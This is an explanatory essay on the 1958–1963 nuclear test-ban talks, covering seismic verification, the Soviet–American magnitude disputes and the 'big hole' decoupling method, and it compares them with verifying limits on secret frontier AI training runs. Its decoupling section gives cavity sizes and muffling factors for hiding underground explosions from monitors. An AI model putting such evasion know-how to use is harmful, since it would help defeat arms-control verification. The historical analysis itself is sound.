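# Secret Soviet nuclear tests and secret AI training: two disputes over verification

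## The argument that the other side would cheat in secret

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn whether a bomb design works and what it does. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a treaty to end all such tests, but they agreed only on a partial ban. The treaty that their foreign ministers signed in Moscow in August 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It still allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued there. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the following three decades, about one a week. Diplomats did not finish the text of a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT) until 1996.

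The full ban failed largely because American critics argued that the Soviet government would keep testing underground in secret. They said that no instrument could reliably tell a small buried explosion from an earthquake, and that the United States would keep its word and fall behind. Opponents of international limits on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make a similar argument, that a rival state would build such systems in secret. Both disputes are about verification, or how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The older dispute is useful for judging the newer one because seismologists eventually got much better at telling bombs from earthquakes, and we can look at how far that changed what people believed about the Soviet Union.

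### From London to Moscow, 1957 to 1963

Public support for a ban grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion in the open air throws into the atmosphere. In 1954 debris from Bravo, an American test of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT), fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Governments later gave the spread of nuclear weapons as another reason for a ban. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he could see 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote this remark to explain why he wanted a treaty so much.

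The diplomacy took shape in London in 1957, in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. Soviet delegates there accepted monitoring posts on Soviet soil, offered to halt tests for two or three years, and agreed to a British suggestion that technical experts study how to police a ban. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a long test series, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, at the Conference of Experts, and reported that an effective control system was feasible within stated limits. The next day President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. After two last Soviet explosions in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all observed a voluntary moratorium,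 with no treaty or inspectors, for nearly three years. The Soviet government ended it at the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and set off about fifty explosions in the next three months, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966). The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962, and a committee of eighteen nations took over that March. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated by letter over how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would have to allow on its territory, but did not agree. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

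Much of the delay came from a dispute over what should come first. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, American negotiators had held since 1946 that a working control system must precede any political agreement, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. The Americans reasoned that because the Soviet state controlled its press and territory, it might be able to test in secret, and a ban without controls would then bind only the side that could not keep secrets. Soviet officials replied that inspections before a ban would be legalised spying, and that the Soviet Union would open itself up and get nothing in return.

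Each government had some reason for its suspicion. Burr and Montford note that Eisenhower valued inspection partly because it would bring what he called "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A Soviet refusal of inspectors was therefore poor evidence that the Soviet Union meant to test in secret, because a government that meant to keep the treaty but wanted to hide its weakness would also have refused them.

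The technical talks of 1958 were a way around the quarrel, but the two sides understood them differently. In a letter of 28 April 1958 Eisenhower called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would work out its details, whereas American officials meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible. The Soviet delegation therefore included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The three American delegates were physicists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

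### The American camps

American officials and scientists were divided over a test ban from the start. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, leaned towards a ban. The Department of Defense opposed one, as did the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and tested the bombs, whose chairman, Lewis Strauss, played down the danger of fallout. Among the physicists, Edward Teller, whom the press called the father of the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence of the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted testing to continue. Hans Bethe was the most prominent scientific advocate of a ban, and much of the President's Science Advisory Committee also supported one. Eisenhower had set up that committee in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, with James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as its chairman.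 The delegates Eisenhower chose for Geneva were also divided. Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the delegation's chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral.

Bethe's case for a test ban was as much military as moral. He thought that the United States was ahead in weapon design and that a ban would preserve its lead, which further testing by both sides would erode. An inter-agency panel he chaired reported in April 1958 that the risks of a ban were small and the political advantages large. But members of a working group of early 1958, apparently the same panel, could not agree whether a halt would leave the United States militarily better or worse off, according to the group's conclusions in the State Department's published records.

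Teller objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. He had already made this point in the January 1958 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, half a year before the Conference of Experts met, and TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger* brought the article to a wider public. He wrote that a test is easy to notice only if the tester carries it out in the most obvious way. He compared the problem to Prohibition, when the United States outlawed alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and argued that the bootlegger has a great advantage over the police. The police have to watch everywhere, all the time, with methods that the bootlegger can study, and he chooses the time and the route. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, took up a suggestion from Teller and within a year of the article had worked out how to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground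 cavity.

The comparison to bootlegging describes the search well but is misleading about the stakes. A bootlegger who loses a truck can send another the next night, but a government whose secret test is discovered loses the treaty and whatever it hoped to gain from the other side's restraint.

Teller also had an objection that did not depend on cheating, and better seismographs would not have removed it. He wanted smaller and lighter warheads, for which designers needed experiments. In *Note From Gray to Goodpaster*, an internal White House paper, Gray recorded Teller's view that a moratorium would not be to the American advantage "in any case". During the suspension the AEC and the Pentagon pressed for a return to low-fallout tests for similar reasons, TIME reported. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that only an energetic test programme in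 all environments could secure American superiority. Teller opposed the 1963 treaty even though hardly anyone doubted that instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere. He told the Senate that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn about weapons effects.

### The four premises

The adversary argument is the claim that restraint is unsafe because the other side would break the agreement in secret and gain by it. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

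1. The rival government wants to cheat.
2. It can cheat without anyone seeing.
3. What it gained in secret would matter.
4. The other side would learn of it too late to respond.

Therefore, do not agree.

Teller stated the second premise in its strongest form in an address to alumni of Fordham College in New York, printed as the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Goal of Peace* (1960). He said that under a ban "we have no way of knowing whether the Russians are testing or not." He meant tests underground and in space, since he allowed in the same address that monitors could police the atmosphere and the oceans. He also distinguished detection, noticing that something shook the ground, from identification, establishing whether it was a bomb. He saw identification as the problem, because instruments could record waves from small underground explosions but also from a great many earthquakes.

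Detection bears only indirectly on the third premise. Better instruments lower the yield, or energy, of the largest explosion a cheat can hide, but how much a designer can learn from an explosion of that size depends on how bombs work. Yield is usually given in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15. According to Gray's note, American officials thought a violator could get weapons below 1 kiloton and a neglected class below 5 from hidden underground tests, and lighter versions of the big weapons from hidden tests at very high altitude. Whether that would have shifted the balance between two countries that already had hydrogen bombs was a matter of judgment, and by 1962 Bethe thought both sides had relatively little left to learn.

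The events of 1961, which people on both sides remembered, bear on the fourth premise. When Bethe reviewed the new Soviet series, he concluded that the Soviet laboratories had "probably been working full speed during the whole moratorium" and had very likely begun specific preparations by March 1961, five months before the first explosion. The Americans had prepared little. Their government had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, for fear that the purchase would look like a plan to break the moratorium. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret and gained by it. But it tested openly, and no seismograph could have detected the preparations, because nothing had yet exploded.

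American officials therefore proposed other kinds of remedies. In 1962 they asked that heads of state periodically declare that no test preparations were under way, and that each side allow a number of visits a year to its declared test sites. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs made their support for the treaty depend on a strong underground programme, well-kept laboratories, the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring. Only the last condition concerns instruments. Being ready to resume tests directly weakens the argument's fourth premise, because it shortens the time a response would take.

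On the first premise, instruments can affect what a rival wants only by making discovery more likely. In December 1958 the journalist Earl Voss reported, in the Air & Space Forces Association's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, that some American officials thought a fifty percent risk of being caught would be enough to deter the Soviet Union or any other power. He also reported that some State Department officials believed a genuine ban would suit Moscow, because it would help to stigmatise the weapons the West relied on against larger Soviet armies and to keep West Germany and China from getting the bomb. If they were right, a secret test would have put at risk a ban that the Soviet government valued.

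Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on a comparison with a world that has no agreement. Without a ban, a rival could test whatever it liked, while a cheater under a ban would test a few small devices underground with great difficulty. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, made this comparison and favored a treaty because he judged that the United States ran the greater risk without one. The Joint Chiefs also made it but reached the opposite conclusion, because they expected the United States to win an open competition. Their disagreement had little to do with how well a seismograph in Norway or Oklahoma could identify a Soviet explosion.

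### The same argument about AI

For AI, the forbidden act would be a training run, in which developers feed a very large body of data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers and correct those numbers step by step until the program performs well. A run at the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The computing power a run uses is called its compute. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and write the totals as powers of ten. Many proposals for limits rely on this count because an outsider can estimate it more easily than what a model will be able to do. An agreement's rules would apply to runs above a set amount of compute, called the compute threshold.

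Training runs are measured in FLOP, and the hardware that performs them is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is a quantity of chips of any make with the same performance as one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At that lower rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is roughly 29,000 H100e running for 100 days, or 2,900 running for nearly three years.

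Applied to AI training, the adversary argument is that a rival government wants a more capable system than the agreement allows, that it can assemble the chips and run them unseen, that the resulting model would give it a military or economic advantage, and that other countries would find out only once the model was in use. The third and fourth premises may be stronger for AI than they were for nuclear tests in 1958. A training run produces the model itself, which its owners can copy and use within days, whereas a state that has measurements from a nuclear test must still build and deploy the weapon. The second premise is weaker for AI. A small crew can set off an underground explosion in a shaft, and it is over in a fraction of a second, while the run just described would use 29,000 chips and tens of megawatts of electricity for more than three months.

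## How seismographs were to tell a bomb from an earthquake, 1958 to 1959

When a bomb goes off deep enough underground, its fallout, light and sound stay there, and only a tremor reaches other countries. Earthquakes cause similar tremors many thousands of times a year. The test-ban talks of 1958 and 1959 therefore depended on seismology, then a small academic subject. According to Richards and Zavales, only a few tens of institutions practised it, and most kept their records on paper and rarely showed them to outsiders.

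### What a distant station records

Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of wave. The negotiators worked almost entirely with the fastest, the P-wave (for *primus*, because it arrives first), which moves through rock much as sound moves through air. A seismograph records the ground's movement as a wavering line called a seismogram.

The wave fades unevenly with distance. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist who presented much of the American data, followed it from Nevada along a line of temporary stations running east to Maine. In *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1959) he reported that between 200 and 1,100 km its amplitude, or the size of the swing, fell in inverse proportion to the cube of the distance, so at 1,000 km it was 125 times weaker than at 200 km. A layer deep in the upper mantle, where waves travel more slowly, spreads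 them out so much that little of their energy surfaces between about 1,000 and 2,000 km from the source, a belt seismologists called the shadow zone. Farther out, waves that have passed through deeper rock come up with relatively large amplitude, so a station 2,200 km away may get a better record than one at 1,500 km.

Seismologists locate the source of a wave by comparing the times at which it reached different stations. They need at least four arrival times because they have four unknowns to find (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin). They also have to decide which marks on the various seismograms belong to the same event, which could be hard, as it was with Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test of 19 September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the test only up to 400 km away. When scientists protested, the Commission raised the distance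 to 3,700 km because of a single record from Alaska. But that record contained many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, and someone who did not already know the time of the shot would have had little reason to choose the right one.

After locating an event, seismologists still had to determine whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The only test that both sides accepted in 1958 was the direction in which the ground first moved, called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake usually happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the rock ahead of them and pulling the rock behind, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. One clear downward first motion is enough to rule out an explosion. Upward first motion at every station does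 not prove that there was one, because the downward part of an earthquake's pattern may have fallen where there was no station. If seismologists could not rule out an explosion, the event remained unidentified.

The method also needs a much stronger signal than detection does. Wind and ocean waves keep the ground trembling, and the first swing of a P-wave is often smaller than the ones that follow. If noise hides the first swing, the person reading the seismogram may mistake the second for it, and the second goes the opposite way. An explosion then looks like an earthquake, or an earthquake seems to lack the downward start that would have ruled out an explosion. As a result, the network that the United States already had for watching Soviet tests could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100 percent certainty but could not identify them as nuclear, according to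 *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

### One shot and three networks

When the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958, Rainier was the only underground nuclear explosion it had data from. The Soviet delegates thought that theory and records of TNT explosions would make up for the missing data. The Americans answered that the Rainier readings were too inconsistent to extrapolate from. Western experts estimated that the world's existing seismograph stations could detect and identify 5 percent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more, 50 percent of those equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and 90 percent of those equivalent to 20 kilotons or more.

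Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He had spaced them to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and he wanted ordinary seismograph stations to do the rest of the work of detecting underground explosions. Western delegates objected that the country under suspicion would run many of those stations. By switching a few wires, a technician could make an upward first motion look like a downward one, and a bomb would be recorded as an earthquake.

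Two young physicists, Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND, gave the American reply. They required a clear first motion at five stations and wanted to identify 90 percent of events down to 1 kiloton, which would have taken about 650 stations. Fedorov refused. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers spread over a small area, and ten ships to listen for explosions in the air and the sea.

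The compromise depended on giving up 1 kiloton as the design target. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (1959), written for a CIA journal, the Western side proposed designing for 5 kilotons instead. The Soviet experts calculated that 130 posts would be enough at that level, while the Western experts wanted 160 to 170. Shortly before the end of the talks, the Soviet delegates accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil with at least 30 people at each.

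The agreed network was still sparse for this method, which needed five good readings. In earthquake regions, posts were to be about 1,000 km apart, so an average event would have only three or four within 1,000 km. At least one or two readings would therefore usually have to come from beyond the shadow zone, more than 2,000 km away.

The experts reported that this system would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more and locate them to within about five miles. The 90 percent was the share of earthquakes that the network could identify as earthquakes, not the chance of detecting a bomb. The rest would remain suspect until someone visited the site. Estimates of the number of these unidentified events ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The system could identify only a small percentage of events at 1 kiloton.

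Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban so that it could test in secret while the West stopped. Scoville reported that every Western representative he discussed this with had since changed his mind. He argued that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive system, whereas the Soviet delegates had pressed for one that worked at 1 kiloton. This evidence is weaker than he claimed, because they had asked for that sensitivity from about 100 posts, which could not have provided it. Their acceptance of foreign staff and, in principle, of on-site inspections is stronger evidence, since both were real concessions for a closed country.

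### The shots of October 1958

Before the diplomats met on 31 October, all three powers hurried through another round of tests. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, included several underground shots and gave seismologists their first chance to check the Geneva figures. Barth counts seven underground shots, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and say that only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons, or 22 according to Barth), gave data good enough for judging the control system. The counts of useful shots seem to differ because a shot can be strong enough to measure and still be too weak to show how a worldwide network would perform. On either count, the experts had data from only a handful of explosions at one site.

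The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a secret meeting in Washington on 30 December at which the results were presented. The signal's largest swing was about 60 percent of what Rainier had led people to expect. Beyond 2,000 km, where the Geneva network would need to take some of its readings, the first motion was also a smaller part of the signal than expected. A group of seismologists working for the Air Force concluded that what the experts had said about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Romney's group also decided that first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise to be reliable, rather than twice as large, as the experts had assumed.

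Romney found that amplitude rises in proportion to yield, so if signals are 60 percent as strong as expected, an explosion needs about 1.7 times the yield to produce the expected amplitude. The stricter rule on noise multiplies the required yield by another 1.5. By this rough calculation, the two together raise 5 kilotons to about 12.5, and the weak first motion at long range would have to account for the rest of the increase to 20.

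The officials at the meeting knew they had little data. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in Geneva, said that the new data were much better than those from the Rainier test but that more tests might move the estimates either up or down. He also said that the Geneva system could still detect nearly as much as before, and that the main loss was in its ability to tell explosions from earthquakes. The group decided to tell the Soviet delegation before the story reached the newspapers, and on 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, did so.

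Romney then gave Congress a much more alarming number. At 5 kilotons and above, he testified, the Geneva network would leave between 700 and 3,000 events a year that nobody could tell from explosions, instead of 20 to 100, and 100 to 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China. (By the early 1970s seismologists put that last number at about zero.)

The Hardtack readings alone cannot explain an increase of that size. Seismologists measure an event by its magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold change in the amplitude of ground motion. A signal at 60 percent of the expected strength is about 0.2 of a unit lower. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale, so a drop of 0.2 brings in about 1.7 times as many. Even if first motion had failed completely, and the network had identified none of the earthquakes instead of 90 percent,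 the number of unidentified events would have grown by only another factor of ten, to about 17 times the old figure. Romney's figures were 30 to 35 times the old ones. He must also have assumed that there were more earthquakes to begin with, which the Nevada explosions could not have shown.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to repair the system. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, its members thought the system's weakness was that it relied so heavily on a single sign. They estimated that slower waves, which travel along the surface, would by themselves be enough to rule out a bomb for at least a quarter of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. They suggested installing a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten, and placing seismometers in deep boreholes, away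 from the noise. They also proposed filling the gaps between posts in earthquake regions with unmanned stations 170 km apart, about 35 for every manned post. On average, nine of those stations would then record a usable first motion from a 1-kiloton explosion. Romney, who gave Congress the grimmest estimate of the Geneva network, also signed the report, so he too believed that a better network was possible.

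### Two lines through the same explosions

Soviet diplomats refused to discuss the new data until November 1959. The experts met again in Geneva that month and in December as Technical Working Group 2. Fedorov and Fisk led the two main delegations, as they had in 1958. The Soviets wanted to keep the 1958 report intact as the basis for a treaty, while the Americans had instructions to update its estimates.

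Everything depended on how large an earthquake a given bomb would resemble. Romney fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The Soviet seismologists, led in this argument by Yurii Riznichenko, answered with M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y. The two formulas give these magnitudes:

| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula | Difference |
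|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

They almost agree for the largest shots and differ most at 1 kiloton, where a secret test would be most likely. The Soviet experts had left the smaller explosions out of their fit, so they extrapolated their 1-kiloton figure from larger shots, even though the omitted data would have been most useful at that size.

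If a bomb of a given size registers at a higher magnitude, a test ban is easier to police, because fewer earthquakes are that large. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000. The Soviet side first estimated 7,400, then 3,000 in its final report.

The two formulas explain only part of the gap between these totals, though Barth treats the totals as a consequence of the formulas. A difference of 0.55 in magnitude changes the number of earthquakes by a factor of about three and a half, but 25,000 is more than eight times 3,000. The two sides must also have disagreed about how many earthquakes of a given size occur, and the bomb data had no bearing on that question.

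There is also some doubt about which formula the Americans used. Richards and Zavales say that Romney apparently worked with m = 3.9 + 2/3 log Y, although his published paper has the version Barth gives, m = 3.65 + log Y. The first formula fits several American numbers better. For Blanca, at 22 kilotons, it gives 4.8, the average the American delegation calculated from its readings, while the published formula gives 5.0. At 1 kiloton, the first formula gives 3.9. Romney had put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year, and by the tenfold rule that makes about 25,000 at 3.9 or more, the American total.

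The most likely explanation is that the Americans used both formulas, on different scales. Charles Richter had invented magnitude for nearby earthquakes in California, and extending it to distant ones had produced three scales that did not quite match. Riznichenko accused the Americans of choosing the scale that gave the lowest readings. Romney called Riznichenko's presentation "an incredibly complicated distortion of the magnitude scales". If the formula with 3.9 is the right one to compare with the Soviet formula, the two lines were parallel and only 0.3 magnitude units apart. That gap would account for a twofold difference in the number of earthquakes, and the remaining fourfold difference would come from the earthquake counts. According to Jacobson and Stein, such measurements had a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, which is larger than the gap. A formula published in 1981 for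 the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kiloton.

### The seismograph and the missing stations

The Soviet delegates also objected to the seismograph the Americans had used to record the Hardtack shots. Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology had designed it, and it differed somewhat from the one specified in the 1958 report. Ivan Pasechnik, the Soviet instrument specialist, argued that it distorted the signal. The objection had some basis, since every seismograph responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others, and two models can draw different lines for the same ground movement. But the Soviet side used the objection to dismiss the new data altogether.

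The American answers were not fully consistent. Fisk said that no existing seismograph, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. Other Americans tried to show that the Benioff did. Earlier in the year the United States had said that the Hardtack instruments outperformed equipment of the specified kind in trials with small chemical explosions. That was the most useful of the three replies, because it addressed whether the readings were good enough, which the wording of the report could not settle. The working group never resolved the matter.

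The argument over which readings to count was more substantial. A seismologist calculates a magnitude at each station, correcting for distance, and averages the results. For Blanca, Riznichenko wanted to drop two stations in southern California, Woody and Barrett, which had read far lower than the others, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km away. Stations at those distances are in the shadow zone, where signals are weak regardless of the explosion's size, so they pull the average down if the correction for distance doesn't fully account for this. Without either group, Blanca's magnitude came out at 5.1, compared with the American figure of 4.8.

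Romney replied that his side used all the data and used it properly. John Tukey, a Princeton mathematician, said that almost any other statistician would look at the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Tukey's objection is serious, because discarding low readings always raises the average, and Riznichenko had not first worked out how large the error in the shadow zone was. But the Americans had made a similar judgment when they lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06 because readings from the seven best stations near the shot now looked too high. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, so a few decisions of this kind could change the result a lot.

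### Did the experts divide by nationality?

Barth concludes that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". The record of Technical Working Group 2 supports him. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph, and no American criticised it. Bethe wanted a test ban and Albert Latter of RAND opposed one, but together they defended the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, while the Soviet experts attacked it.

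The agreement between Bethe and Latter also weakens the suspicion that the American reading was political, since Bethe had every reason to prefer the optimistic figures but did not adopt them. In secret in December 1958, American officials said much the same as their delegates later said in Geneva, though they admitted more doubt, and Barth found no instruction to stress disagreement with the Soviet side. London was pressing Washington to soften its terms for a treaty, yet in the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* British experts accepted the same table of the control system's estimated capability as the Americans. The Soviet scientists' private views, by contrast, are unknown, and Barth found nothing to show that they disbelieved their own arguments.

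Nationality does not explain the scientists' positions in 1958, however. Soviet experts had offered optimistic figures for how far away instruments could detect an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations and showed that the ranges were much shorter, and the Soviet delegation accepted nearly all of the Western text. Scoville says the Rainier data also gradually persuaded the Soviet experts that identification was harder than they had thought. The Americans, too, were more hopeful that summer than in 1959. Jacobson and Stein suspect that Eisenhower's scientific advisers let their wish for a more orderly world keep them from stressing how uncertain the estimates were.

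A better explanation is that accepting Western numbers could have brought a treaty closer in 1958, but in 1959 it would have meant reopening the only technical agreement the Soviet delegates had. The data were thin enough that either reading was defensible, so nothing forced them to accept the Western one. Press, one of the American delegates, later wrote in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* about the pitfalls of telling scientists to behave like scientists when everyone knew that the final decisions would rest on other grounds. About two years after Hardtack, he still estimated that the smallest explosion the proposed system could deal with was between 5 and 20 kilotons.

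The working group could not agree on a joint statement. It sent the diplomats a report of its proceedings with four annexes. One set out the agreed technical improvements, and in the other three the Soviet, British and American delegations each gave their own view.

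## Hiding an explosion in a large cavity

The estimates that experts argued over in 1958 and 1959 assumed a bomb buried in the usual way, with rock packed tightly around it. In March 1959, physicists at RAND calculated that a government that wanted to cheat might make the seismic wave 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in the middle of a very large underground cavity. They called this decoupling, because the empty space separates the explosion from the rock. Negotiators came to call it the big hole.

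### Why a cavity weakens the wave

The 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957 was carried out without a large cavity around the bomb. The explosion briefly opened a hole about 17 m in radius before the roof fell in. Engineers who later drilled into the site found the solid radioactive debris in a thin shell at that radius. The rock was crushed from there out to about 40 m. Brown and Bethe's *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, apparently written for Bethe's panel of early 1958, estimated that about 1 percent of the energy had gone into the seismic wave.

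Rock that has cracked or flowed stays pushed outwards. The volume of this lasting displacement determines the strength of the slow vibrations, below about one per second, that reach stations thousands of kilometres away. In a large cavity, the explosion's energy mostly heats the gas, which presses on the whole wall at once. If the pressure is low enough, the rock behaves elastically, giving slightly without breaking.

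The physicists' numbers allow a rough check of RAND's figure of 300. A 1-kiloton bomb in a cavity of 26 m radius, dug in salt 1 km down, raises the pressure to about 100 atmospheres. Salt is stiff enough that the wall moves outwards by only 6 mm, which displaces about 50 cubic metres. At Rainier the rock 110 m from the bomb moved outwards by 15 cm. A sphere of that radius expanding by 15 cm displaces about 23,000 cubic metres, or 13,000 per kiloton. The displacement per kiloton was therefore about 250 times that of the cavity, which is close to RAND's figure, though this ignores the difference between salt and tuff, the soft volcanic rock around Rainier.

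Enlarging the cavity further does not weaken the seismic signal. The wall moves by *pa*/4μ, where *p* is the pressure, *a* the radius of the cavity and μ the rigidity of the rock. Multiplying by the wall's area, 4π*a*², gives a displaced volume of π*pa*³/μ. Since the pressure falls as 1/*a*³, the radius cancels, and the signal depends only on the energy released and the rock.

### How large the hole must be

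The size of the cavity therefore depends on how much pressure the rock can take before it stops behaving elastically. *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) compares this pressure with the overburden pressure, which comes from the weight of the rock above and is about 200 atmospheres at a depth of 1 km. Rock has almost no strength when pulled apart, so gas at more than three times the overburden pressure would split sound rock around the cavity. Gas at just the overburden pressure would force open any existing cracks. The strictest limit comes from the brief spike in pressure when the shock wave first bounces off the wall. To keep the salt from flowing during this spike, the steady pressure afterwards has to stay below about half the overburden pressure.

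Hiding an explosion at a depth of 1 km in salt requires a cavity of 70,000 cubic metres for each kiloton of yield. Because the volume is proportional to yield, the cavity's radius is about 26 m times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A bomb eight times as powerful therefore needs a cavity only twice as wide. Seismic amplitude is roughly proportional to yield, so a signal 300 times weaker looks like that of a bomb 300 times smaller.

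| Yield | Cavity volume (cubic metres) | Diameter | Apparent yield at a factor of 300 | Apparent yield at a factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 70,000 | 51 m | 3 tons | 14 tons |
| 5 kilotons | 350,000 | 87 m | 17 tons | 71 tons |
| 20 kilotons | 1.4 million | 140 m | 67 tons | 290 tons |
| 100 kilotons | 7 million | 240 m | 330 tons | 1.4 kilotons |
| 300 kilotons | 21 million | 340 m | 1 kiloton | 4.3 kilotons |

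(The last column uses the factor that American scientists measured with a nuclear explosion in 1966.)

By RAND's figure, a 300-kiloton bomb, with twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a 1-kiloton explosion, which the Geneva network could rarely identify. The tester would need a cavity 340 m across. Latter (1960) wrote in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that construction engineers thought a cavity for a 100-kiloton explosion was feasible.

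### From RAND to Geneva

Before RAND's work, Brown and Bethe had suggested that a large chamber, perhaps in a salt dome, might cut the signal tenfold, so that 5 kilotons would look like half a kiloton. They thought that doing the same for 50 kilotons would be very costly and perhaps impossible. If their paper was part of the panel's report, Teller was wrong to say that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion, though it had not foreseen a 300-fold reduction. Latter, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan arrived at that figure when they worked out the theory at Teller's suggestion.

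The Berkner panel, which was looking for ways to repair the Geneva system, examined the idea in the same month. It calculated that a cavity could reduce the signal even more, by a factor of about 700, so a network able to detect 5 kilotons would miss an explosion of 3.5 megatons. But the panel told the White House only that a tester could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". It based the factor of ten on two of the October 1958 shots, Evans and Tamalpais. They had about the same yield, but the signal from Evans was ten times weaker, even though nobody had tried to muffle it.

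The panel had good reasons for its caution, which *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* lists. Its members were "entirely ignorant" of how often rock at that depth has cracks, and they did not know how much pressure the rock could withstand. Heat might blast material off the cavity wall and push the wall outwards. The theory also predicted a ground shock thirty times weaker than the one observed from bombs of the same yield exploded in the open air, and the panel could not explain why. It asked for trials with chemical explosives and then with nuclear ones. Bethe, Latter and Romney were among those who signed.

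The panel also considered other tricks, such as firing during a large earthquake or setting off several charges in a pattern that would weaken the upward first motion and strengthen the downward swing after it. It thought many of these would make detection harder, but each had drawbacks that roughly offset its advantages.

In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, Killian advised his successor as Eisenhower's science adviser to tell the Soviet Union everything about what he called the "Latter Hole", including the uncertainties, and to propose joint experiments. He doubted that anything short of nuclear shots would convince anyone. If the Soviet government accepted, both sides would get evidence. If the factor proved very large, the United States might have to drop the underground part of a ban, and if it proved small, both sides would have a solid basis for designing a monitoring system.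 If the Soviet government refused, the United States would at least have shown the world that it had tried. He hoped the experiments would take two years, not three to five.

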